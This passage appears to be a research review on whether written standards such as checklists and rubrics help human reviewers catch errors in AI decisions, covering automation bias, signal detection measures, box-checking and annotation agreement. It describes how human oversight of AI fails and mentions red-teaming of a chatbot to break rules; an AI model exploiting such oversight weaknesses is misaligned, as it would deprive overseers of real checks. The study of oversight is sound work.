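# Do explicit written standards help human reviewers catch errors in AI decisions?

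## What a written standard is, and how error detection is measured

In human oversight of AI, a person (the reviewer) checks what an AI system decides or recommends and can accept, correct or reject it. Organisations use human oversight for welfare claims, credit, recruitment and medical diagnosis, and the law increasingly requires it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The reviewer can rely on personal judgement alone or use a written standard, meaning any explicit text to check the decision against.

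In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system has refused a claim because the household's income is over the limit, and a caseworker has to approve the refusal or send it back. With no guidance, she reads the refusal letter, sees an income figure above the limit, and approves. If she has the eligibility rules as a checklist, she reaches the item "one-off payments left out of income?" and opens the bank records. She finds that the system counted an insurance payout as wages, and sends the refusal back.

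The checklist might not help, however. On a busy afternoon, she might tick the item because the letter contains an income figure, without opening the records. The mistake might be in something the checklist doesn't cover, such as the number of children. (The next section discusses coverage, the share of errors that a standard names.) She might also send back correct refusals because an item about supporting documents is hard to satisfy.

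### Kinds of written standard

| Kind | What it contains | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A condition that settles the case once the facts are known | "Refuse if monthly income, without one-off payments, exceeds the limit" |
| Rubric | A list of criteria, with a description of what meets each one | "Reasons: adequate if the letter names the rule and the figures behind it" |
| Checklist | Items to check one by one, usually with a yes or no | "Income matches bank records? Household size matches the register?" |
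| Guideline | Advice that leaves room for judgement | "Give weight to hardship that the records may not show" |
| Reference answer | A known or agreed correct answer to compare with the output | A senior colleague's own decision on the same claim |

The kinds of standard overlap, and the caseworker's checklist is a set of rules written as questions. They differ mostly in how much they leave the reviewer to decide. A reference answer seems to leave the least, but producing one also takes judgement. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System for Mammography*, a Japanese test of breast-screening software, two radiologists discussed each image and agreed on a reference answer, using pathology findings and MRI scans. They recorded an image as negative if a lesion had apparently left no visible trace on the mammogram. That answer is fair for judging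 what anyone could have seen in the image, but wrong for judging whether the patient had a lesion.

A standard can also either describe a correct decision or give the reviewer a procedure. "A correct refusal rests on income from the last three months" describes the decision, while "Open the bank records and add up the last three months" is a procedure. A caseworker can follow the procedure exactly without knowing what would make a refusal wrong, or know what makes a refusal correct but never open the records.

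*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, distinguishes between procedures and criteria in its advice on training. It recommends that operators learn which actions to perform, such as approving or rejecting an output. Where a task has no clear ground truth, they also need criteria for judging whether a decision is good or correct. One of its examples is the Polish employment service, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support from 2014 to 2019. Advisers had the authority to override it but no clear guidelines on when or how. They also had excessive workloads, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, so clearer guidelines alone would probably not have solved the problem.

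Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Of these, a written standard can supply only part of the knowledge.

### Automation bias

People who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept the machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description, in which people use the output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the benefits office, a reviewer with this bias would rely on the refusal letter instead of checking the bank records.

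*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues), published in May 2023, well before today's AI systems, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from benign to malignant. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced.

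Those drops are very large, but they do not carry over directly to a working clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones and does not show how the same people would have rated those 12 images with no suggestion.

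A smaller eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review does include that comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Experience may protect readers better than the mammography figures suggest. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of those scans unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%, though each group made only 30 readings per condition.

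BI-RADS is a written standard, and every radiologist in the mammography experiment used it, but it did not stop them from following wrong suggestions. Since nobody worked without BI-RADS, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done worse without it.

### Catching more errors or just flagging more

A count of caught errors is a poor test of a standard, because a caseworker who sends back every refusal catches every error. Signal detection theory deals with this problem. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who oversee AI. They also observe that measuring the detection of unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. So a written standard of some sort is part of the measurement before any reviewer sees it.

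The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer flags. The theory assumes that every decision looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to choose a threshold and flag every decision that looks more suspicious than that.

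Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, or how different wrong and right decisions look to this reviewer. Response bias, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(50%) is 0, while z(84%) is about 1 and z(10%) is about −1.28. When flagging is the response of interest, a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the reviewer flags readily.

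Suppose the caseworker and her colleagues review 1,000 AI decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The table compares their results without a standard and with two hypothetical ones.

| | H | F | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ | c | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 86.0% |
| Standard A | 70% | 10% | 70 | 90 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 88.0% |
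| Standard B | 70% | 22.4% | 70 | about 202 | 1.28 | 0.12 | 76.8% |

Reviewers catch 20 more errors under either standard, but only A improves discrimination, their ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones. Under B they discriminate as well as before but are more suspicious, so they also send back about 112 more correct decisions. A manager could have got the same result as B without a standard by telling reviewers to send back any decision they doubt.

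B is still worth having if a missed error does more than about five and a half times the harm of a false alarm. That is plausible when the error leaves a family without rent money and the false alarm takes up half an hour of somebody's time. No single value of c is correct everywhere. In a model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the best setting depends on who is more accurate, because being ready to accept the AI's advice helps when the AI outperforms the person and can hurt when it does not.

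Plain accuracy, shown in the last column, can mislead. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 decisions unread would catch no errors but still be right 900 times, or 90%, which is higher than the accuracy in any row of the table.

Shifts like B's occur in experiments. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they judged whether a theme was present, and randomly assigned them to different forms of AI help. People who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes, but their accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly from those of people without help.

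*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with five language models, not people, as the reviewers. The researchers deliberately planted errors in the material, so they knew what should be caught, and varied how thoroughly each recommendation described its own checking. When the evidence was not labelled with the option it described, the models' false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no description of checking to 60% with the most elaborate one, and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Hits stayed at 99% or above, and d′ did not fall. Neither experiment varied a written standard. But if a recommendation or a wordy description of checking can shift reviewers' decision threshold without changing discrimination, a checklist might do the same, and a study that reports only hits would not detect the shift.

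So a good test must include correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Wixted calls this omission surprisingly common in memory research, and it is just as damaging here, because A and B look identical if every decision in the test is wrong. In a small test, a reviewer might catch all 25 planted errors, which makes H 100% and leaves z with no finite value. The usual fix is to count 24.5 out of 25, which makes H 98%. The formulas also assume that the two groups of impressions are equally spread out, but in real data they often aren't.

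### Why agreement and completed forms are not enough

Outside experiments, nobody may know which decisions were wrong. Researchers and managers then tend to measure something easier.

One candidate measure is inter-rater agreement, the extent to which reviewers give the same verdict on the same case beyond what chance would produce. Raw percentages overstate this because they include chance matches. Two caseworkers who each approve 90% of refusals at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two in fact agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two raters and with missing data. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, two people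 who used the same rubric to classify 103 of the models' stated reasons reached a kappa of 0.87, which is high.

Low agreement between reviewers is a sign of error, because when two reviewers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, since reviewers can make the same mistakes. Two caseworkers who send back the same ten correct refusals and approve every wrong one have a kappa of 1 and a hit rate of zero. Automation bias can cause such shared errors by leading reviewers to follow the same wrong suggestion, and so can a checklist with a mistake in it. Agreement with the machine is also hard to interpret. An audit that EDPS cites found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that rates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The rate could be that high because the system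 is excellent or because the officers had stopped checking its recommendations.

The other candidate measure is the completed form. Box-checking means going through the steps of a standard without examining the case, so that compliance rises and detection does not. Researchers can measure it by comparing the form with a second record of what people did. Operating teams work through a surgical safety checklist, and some hospitals film them. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the electronic records. The records listed the surgical site as verified in all 45 operations, but the video showed the team verifying it in only 21. The records also listed the site as marked in 29 operations, while the video showed this in none. Some of that gap may come from checks made out of the camera's view, but the two sources differed significantly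 on 21 of the 28 items.

"Compliance" with a checklist can mean that the form was filed or that every item was completed. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found 93% compliance when it counted forms that had reached the patient's chart, but only 22% of the forms had every item ticked. Completion may still be informative. The same paper cites work by van Klei and colleagues in which deaths around surgery were less frequent where teams had completed the checklist, but not where they had left it incomplete. However, teams with time to finish the form may have had easier operations.

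The same confusion can arise in the oversight of AI. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine auditors turning Article 14 into a checklist, with items on whether the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI and whether there is a stop button. An office could truthfully tick every box even if its reviewers caught no errors. They also describe testing whether overseers detect a system's errors while monitoring it for a set period, but this costs far more and the results may not transfer to other settings. Airport security already does something similar during ordinary work. Software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and afterwards shows screeners which ones they found and which they missed. A benefits office could do the same with refusals it knows to be wrong,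 as long as it also counted the correct refusals that its caseworkers sent back.

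## Theory: how a written standard could help or mislead a reviewer

In the benefits office, one checklist item led the caseworker to check the bank records, but on a busy afternoon the caseworker ticked the same item without checking them. Several mechanisms could explain each result, and they call for different remedies. The table lists four ways a standard could help and four ways it could hurt, each with an observation that would confirm it.

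| What the standard does | Observation that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Helps by fixing the criterion | Reviewers who disagreed about a case now agree, and their shared verdict is more often correct |
| Helps by making checking cheaper than deferring | Reviewers open the evidence more often, above all where checking used to take the most work |
| Helps by prompting forgotten items | Hits rise on errors that reviewers recognise at once when somebody points them out |
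| Helps by giving grounds to overrule the machine | Reviewers reject wrong outputs that they used to doubt but approve |
| Hurts by drawing attention away from unlisted errors | Hits on unlisted errors fall below the unaided rate |
| Hurts by replacing "is this right?" with "are the items satisfied?" | Reviewers approve outputs that satisfy every item but are plainly wrong |
| Hurts by adding mental load | Hits fall as the list grows, even on listed errors |
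| Hurts by giving cover for approval | Reviewers approve more of the cases they privately doubt, once a form can justify it |

### Criteria, reminders and grounds to overrule

Two caseworkers can agree on every fact in a file but reach different verdicts if only one of them thinks a refusal letter must show its arithmetic. A single reviewer can also change their criterion during a review. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an AI agent that browses the web. One employee asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five out of six, and decided this was "probably good enough". If the criterion had been written down beforehand, that result would have counted as a failure.

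Reminders matter when the reviewer has the relevant knowledge but doesn't think to use it. In another task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State when it compared the prices of annual aquarium passes and day tickets. Only two participants noticed. Reviewers can easily see why residence might affect the price, so a one-line item in the standard would probably have been enough to prompt them to check.

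Other participants had doubts but did not act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the answer anyway. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight partly as intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. A caseworker can justify intervening to her manager more easily by quoting a criterion or a legal provision than by describing a hunch.

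### The cost of checking

It can be reasonable to accept a machine's answer without checking it when the check takes a lot of work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, through five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some saw only the recommended exit. Others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the advice was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

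In the largest mazes, which are slow to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Seeing the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Spelling out the same route in words ("left, up, right") did not help either, presumably because following the words took about as much effort as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

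Fok and Weld (2023) extend this point in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. They tabulated 29 earlier tests of AI explanations. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in all five tests where they judged that the explanation made verification possible, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score also did better than either alone. Fok and Weld sorted the tests when the results were already known, so the pattern is less convincing than a successful prediction would be.

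The same reasoning about explanations applies to written standards. A checklist item such as "Income matches bank records?" makes checking easier if it links to the right page of the records. If the caseworker has to request the records from another department, she gets only an instruction to do a check that she already found too much work. Fok and Weld also borrow four conditions from research on how groups recognise a correct answer. The group needs a shared set of terms and enough information. Members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a solution, and whoever has solved it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A written standard can provide the terms and some of the knowledge, but not the bank records or the time.

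Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, put the trade-off into a formula. In simplified notation, the net benefit to a worker of checking with effort s is

(1 − p) · V · φ(s) − C(s)

where p is the share of AI outputs that are right, V is what correcting an error is worth to the worker after the trouble of redoing the task, φ(s) is the chance that this much effort finds an error, and C(s) is the cost of the effort. A rational worker chooses the effort that makes the result largest. That can be zero.

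If one AI decision in ten is wrong and a five-minute check finds half of the errors, the caseworker spends 100 minutes on checks for every error she finds. Checking is worthwhile to her only if she values a correction more than that time. A good checklist might cut the check to two minutes and find 80% of errors, which would reduce the time per error found to 25 minutes. But if the AI improves until only one decision in 100 is wrong, that time rises to 250 minutes even with the checklist, and she may do best to approve everything unread. The office, or the family without rent money, may value the correction far more than she does.

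Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. With AI help, the clinician took 117 seconds per case instead of 173, and by the model's estimate caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues also consider paying workers for verification that the institution can observe, which in the model leads more workers to check. In practice, an institution can see that a reviewer ticked a box much more easily than it can see whether the reviewer checked the AI's work.

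Some recent work tries to reduce the work of checking by changing what the AI provides. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, calculates that reviewers have to check all the output of a tool that doesn't indicate its confidence. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share they had to check to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Showing people more answers was less useful in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). Seeing the AI's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence raised people's accuracy where the AI was right, but gave no meaningful gain on the 76 questions it got wrong.

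Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer to testing a written standard. They gave people a list of requirements the agent's answer had to meet, along with the assumptions the agent had made. In an exploratory study, 12 people judged 65% of wrong answers correctly with this list, against 52% with a cited summary and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. However, the tasks differed between formats, and people took longest with the list.

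The researchers then linked the list to the agent's full log, added highlighting, and compared the result with the plain log in a balanced test on 12 new people. Accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the plain log, a difference far too small to establish with so few people. With the new design, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds rather than 271, but those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, rating their confidence 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Because the design changed several things at once, the list may not have caused these differences.

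*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adopts the principle that "verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance", but adds that nearly all the evidence it draws on for human oversight predates agents that work through long tasks.

### How a standard could mislead

The tick marks may partly explain the extra confidence. The interface put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even when the log was wrong. One participant approved an answer because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, but these can make sense even when the answer is wrong.

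Another participant could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the agent's search had been complete. The older psychological evidence on such gaps comes from Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978), which studied diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into branches. People were "quite insensitive to what had been left out", and they judged a branch more important when the researchers split it in two. A checklist with three items on income and none on household size could therefore make income look like the main risk. But the study measured how people judged the importance of possible failures. It does not show that reviewers with an incomplete list find fewer unlisted errors than reviewers with no list. Researchers have since made that comparison with auditors.

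Longer lists of requirements leave fewer gaps but take more time and attention to check. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin's study expected to check only some of the requirements in daily use because there were "too many". Similarly, when Huang and colleagues add a time limit to their model, thorough checking becomes impossible and workers put less effort into verification.

A completed form can also protect the reviewer. If a family appeals, a caseworker who ticked nine boxes before approving the refusal can produce the form instead of having to defend a hunch. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a bare record of "accept" or "reject" will not expose this illusion. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends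 also looking at the reasons for rejections, the time spent on reviews and the cases themselves.

### The coverage model

Whether a list does more good than harm depends largely on coverage, the share of the errors that it names. If k is the coverage, h₁ the hit rate on listed errors and h₂ the hit rate on unlisted ones, then the overall detection rate is

D = k·h₁ + (1 − k)·h₂

Suppose that an unaided reviewer catches 50% of all errors, and that a checklist raises h₁ to 80% but lowers h₂ to 30%. These are made-up figures. For every 100 wrong decisions, the reviewer with the checklist gets these results:

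| Coverage | Listed errors caught | Unlisted errors caught | Total caught | Listed share of the caught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 24 | 40 | 40% |
| 40% | 32 | 18 | 50 | 64% |
| 80% | 64 | 6 | 70 | 91% |

The checklist raises the overall hit rate only if coverage is above 40%. The break-even coverage is (h₀ − h₂) / (h₁ − h₂), where h₀ is the unaided hit rate. If the list does not distract the reviewer, so that h₂ stays at 50%, any coverage above zero helps. If it distracts as much as in the original example but raises h₁ only to 60%, coverage must be above 67%.

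The last column shows why an office could easily overestimate its coverage. When 20% of all errors are on the list, 40% of the errors that reviewers catch are on it, because reviewers are looking for the listed errors. To find the true coverage, somebody has to examine a random sample of decisions without using the list.

Coverage also changes over time. Gaube and colleagues mention model drift, in which an AI system's performance changes after deployment, and suppliers also fix errors that customers report. Suppose the benefits office starts with 100 errors a month, 80 of them on the list, and its reviewers catch 70. The supplier then eliminates 70 of the listed errors. Of the 30 that remain, 10 are on the list, so coverage has fallen from 80% to 33%. Reviewers with the checklist now catch 14 of the 30, while reviewers without it would catch 15. The office may well credit the checklist because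 it now misses 16 errors a month instead of 30, even though the checklist no longer helps.

The model counts only hits, not false alarms, so a list that merely makes reviewers more suspicious will appear to help. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. Finally, it holds h₁ fixed while k changes, but the obvious way to raise coverage is to add items, and a longer list may lower the hit rate on each of them.

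### Precise rules and open-ended standards

Whoever writes the list also has to decide how precise to make it. Legal theorists have long debated a similar choice between rules, such as "refuse if monthly income exceeds the limit", and what they call standards, such as "refuse if the household can reasonably support itself". A written standard in the wider sense can contain both, so "open-ended standard" below means the second kind.

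Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to write than open-ended standards, because somebody has to settle their content in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because everyone who uses one has to work out what it means for the case. If a rule takes 200 extra hours to write and saves six minutes per decision, it recovers the extra time after 2,000 decisions. A benefits office might make that many in a week, while a research ethics committee might never do so. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act in line with a rule, since they can easily find out what it requires. By the same reasoning, a reviewer is more likely to carry out a precise item than a vague one.

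Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) separates how precise a law is from when it becomes precise. The phrase "reasonably support itself" may acquire a detailed meaning after a few years of appeals, which helps later caseworkers but not those who reviewed the first refusals.

Precise rules can also make decisions less accurate. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes rules as generalisations that are likely to include some cases they shouldn't and miss some they should. A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also stops some responsible 15-year-olds and allows some reckless adults to drive. Someone who decides case by case treats the age as a rule of thumb and ignores it when it defeats its purpose, while someone who follows it as a rule applies it even then. Schauer also describes a position in between, in which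 the decision-maker may depart from the rule but must count the value of having a rule as a reason to follow it.

On this account, whether a sentence is a rule depends on how people treat it. Two offices could get different results from the same checklist if one treated it as binding and the other as a set of prompts. An experiment on checklists should therefore report whether reviewers were free to depart from the list.

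A reviewer who checks an AI's decision against the same rule the AI used can catch misapplications of the rule, but not bad results that the rule itself produces. Suppose the income rule makes no exception for one-off payments, and the AI, applying it correctly, refuses a family that received an insurance payout. A caseworker who checks the refusal against the rule will find nothing wrong.

In the coverage model, precise items probably raise h₁ a lot, but only for errors somebody foresaw. An open-ended item such as "is this result fair to the household?" covers nearly everything but may hardly raise h₁. A precise checklist that ends with an open question is an obvious compromise, although a tired reviewer can still tick that last box without considering the question.

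### Rival predictions

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, but they predict different results in the same experiment. Suppose researchers give a checklist to a random half of the reviewers, and the test material contains correct decisions, errors on the list and errors not on it. If the list works as a reminder or makes checks easier, reviewers who have it should catch more of the listed errors and about as many of the unlisted ones, or more if they have time left over. If it draws attention away from unlisted errors, they should catch fewer of those. If hits and false alarms rise together and d′ stays the same, the list has only made reviewers more suspicious.

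A written standard should make reviewers agree more often, whether they share a good criterion or tick the same boxes without examining the AI's decision. Their verdicts should also move closer to correct answers established independently of the standard, but only if they share a good criterion.

Researchers can test whether reviewers skip checks because of the time and effort involved or because they forget, by varying how hard the evidence is to reach. If time and effort are the reason, a list should help much more when the bank records are one click away than when they take a day to arrive. If reviewers forget, a list should help even with errors visible on the page in front of them. Researchers could also test mental load by varying the length of the list, provided that the extra items don't change which errors it covers.

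A written standard could give reviewers grounds to overrule an AI decision they doubt, or an excuse to approve it. Researchers could test this by asking reviewers for a private verdict before the official one. With the standard, reviewers should officially reject a larger share of the wrong decisions they privately doubt if it gives them grounds to overrule, and a smaller share if it gives them an excuse to approve.

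## Rating studies: do written standards make reviewers agree?

Researchers have more often tested whether written standards make reviewers agree than whether they make reviewers correct, because a test of agreement needs no answer key. This evidence bears only indirectly on human oversight of AI, since nobody in these studies had an AI decision to approve or overturn. Most reviewers labelled social media posts, photographs or student essays, though two of the studies used text written by an AI system.

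### Definitions and detailed guidelines

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked 60 people in the UK to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. They randomly assigned 20 people to each of three groups. The opinion group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The definition group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and saw a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, such as women, or people for belonging to one. The guideline group answered the same question as the definition group but had detailed guidelines to consult.

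| Group | Average agreement between two people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement was 73.9%, only slightly above the 67% or so that the kappa of 0.20 implies would have occurred by chance, because roughly four in five verdicts gave the same answer.

The definition probably failed because it replaced one matter of opinion with another. Someone who was unsure whether a post was "hateful" now had to decide whether it was "abusive", which the definition didn't explain. The definition also required a protected group, which is more precise but doesn't help people agree on whether a post is abusive. The opinion and definition groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, which suggests that people with only a definition went on applying their own views. A benefits office would have the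 same problem if it defined "hardship" as "serious financial difficulty", whereas "two months or more of unpaid rent" would settle many more cases.

Roß, Rist and colleagues (2016) had a similar result in an earlier study, *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*. They surveyed people about German posts on the refugee crisis and first showed one group a definition of hate speech. That group's opinions shifted partly towards the definition, but its members agreed with each other no more reliably than people who hadn't seen it, and agreement was very low overall. The researchers concluded that raters need more detailed instructions.

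The choice of posts partly explains the size of the improvement in Röttger's experiment. The researchers picked only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and they recruited equal numbers of men and women to each group because they expected this to increase disagreement. People would disagree less about ordinary posts, many of which are obviously harmless, so guidelines would have less disagreement to remove. The experiment also tested a single set of guidelines as a whole, so it doesn't show which parts helped. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, but the experiment doesn't show how long guidelines can get before people stop consulting them.

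Röttger and colleagues measured only agreement, but there is some evidence that detailed instructions also improve accuracy. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wu and Quinn in which more specific instructions, with concrete examples, made raters more accurate when they lacked relevant knowledge. An experienced caseworker might therefore gain less from detailed guidelines than a new one.

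### Specific rules and a general question

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that the AI company DeepMind trained to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Sparrow is far behind today's systems, but the project made an unusually direct comparison between specific rules and a broad one. In 1,078 conversations, participants tried to make an earlier, less trained chatbot misbehave. In 538 of them, the participant had to try to make it break one particular rule about harm, and in the other 540, a general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful".

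Other raters then judged the conversations against all the rules, including the general one. Two people independently judged each rule, and nobody judged more than five rules per conversation. The researchers combined the answers about specific rules into a single verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of them. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 for that verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general rule (0.29 to 0.46).

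People agreed more when they answered narrow questions, though agreement of 0.53 is still modest. Part of the difference may come from the number of questions rather than their wording, because the combined verdict pools many answers while the verdict on general harm comes from one. An office that adopts a longer list of specific questions would get both effects, but its reviews would take longer.

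The attempts to provoke the chatbot show that people can be given a list of rules and still overlook some of them. Participants who targeted general harm had instructions that listed the specific rules as examples. They still seemed less likely to think of some of these, notably the rule against financial advice, and rarely got the chatbot to break it. Participants assigned that rule succeeded more often. Causing a violation is a different task from spotting one, but a caseworker with a page of rules at the back of a manual may well have the same trouble. A checklist that requires an answer to each item at least ensures that she sees every item.

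The general rule was also useful for finding harms that the specific rules missed. Participants found such harms in at least 19 of 566 conversations that targeted general harm (elsewhere the paper gives the total as 540), and all of them involved misinformation or hazardous information. The specific rules' coverage may be well below the 97% implied by 19 in 566, because many of those conversations may have contained no harm. If 200 of them did, coverage was at most about 90%, and if only 50 did, it was at most 62%. Glaese and colleagues had not tried to write a complete set of rules, and they suggest using the general rule as a catch-all to find new ones.

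### Judging facts and judging violations

The wording of a standard can also change how readily people flag an item. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple policies covering dress, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments in an online forum. Each policy prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each policy, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and had 20 people judge each one under each of two conditions.

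In the factual condition, people reported whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the policy. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a person reported any feature. In the rule condition, people read the policy, decided whether the item violated it, and selected the features that justified their verdict.

People in the rule condition flagged fewer items under all four policies, although both procedures should logically produce the same verdicts. The average gap was a little under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was widest where the facts were debatable. Among the meals on which people in the factual condition often disagreed, 63% received significantly different verdicts in the two conditions.

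Balagopalan and colleagues checked several possible explanations. Some people in a further factual condition learned the purpose of the question, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but their verdicts still differed from those in the rule condition. Asking about "violation" or "compliance" made no significant difference, nor did whether people gave their verdict before or after reporting the facts. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict might harm somebody, whereas a mistake about the sugar in a meal is only an inaccurate description.

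In signal detection terms, this would be a shift in response bias towards leniency. The researchers had no reference answers, since there is no fact about how large a dog must be to count as "large", so they couldn't measure d′ or establish which condition produced better verdicts. Suppose, hypothetically, that caseworkers review 1,000 AI decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Using a list of factual questions, they have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, so they flag 250 decisions. If the office instead asks whether each decision violates the rules, and this raises their threshold without changing d′, they might flag only 151. They would catch fewer errors (55 instead of 70) but also send back fewer correct decisions (96 instead of 180).

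Leniency may not work this way in AI oversight. Someone who judges a photograph of an employee's clothes against a dress code may want to spare the employee. A caseworker who judges a refusal against the eligibility rules could give the benefit of the doubt to the system that refused the claim or to the family that made it, and she would miss more errors only if she favored the system. Balagopalan and colleagues also gave everyone written criteria, either a list of facts to check or a rule to enforce, so their result doesn't show whether people with a standard are more lenient than people without one.

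### Detailed rubrics without much agreement

Röttger's guidelines brought agreement on a yes-or-no question, but agreement is harder to reach when reviewers score the quality of a long answer. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had 15 native Korean speakers score answers that 31 language models had written to questions about Korean culture and society. The annotators had extensive written guidance: a rubric, evaluation criteria, and a reference answer that showed what deserved the top score of 5. They also received half an hour of training and had to justify their scores.

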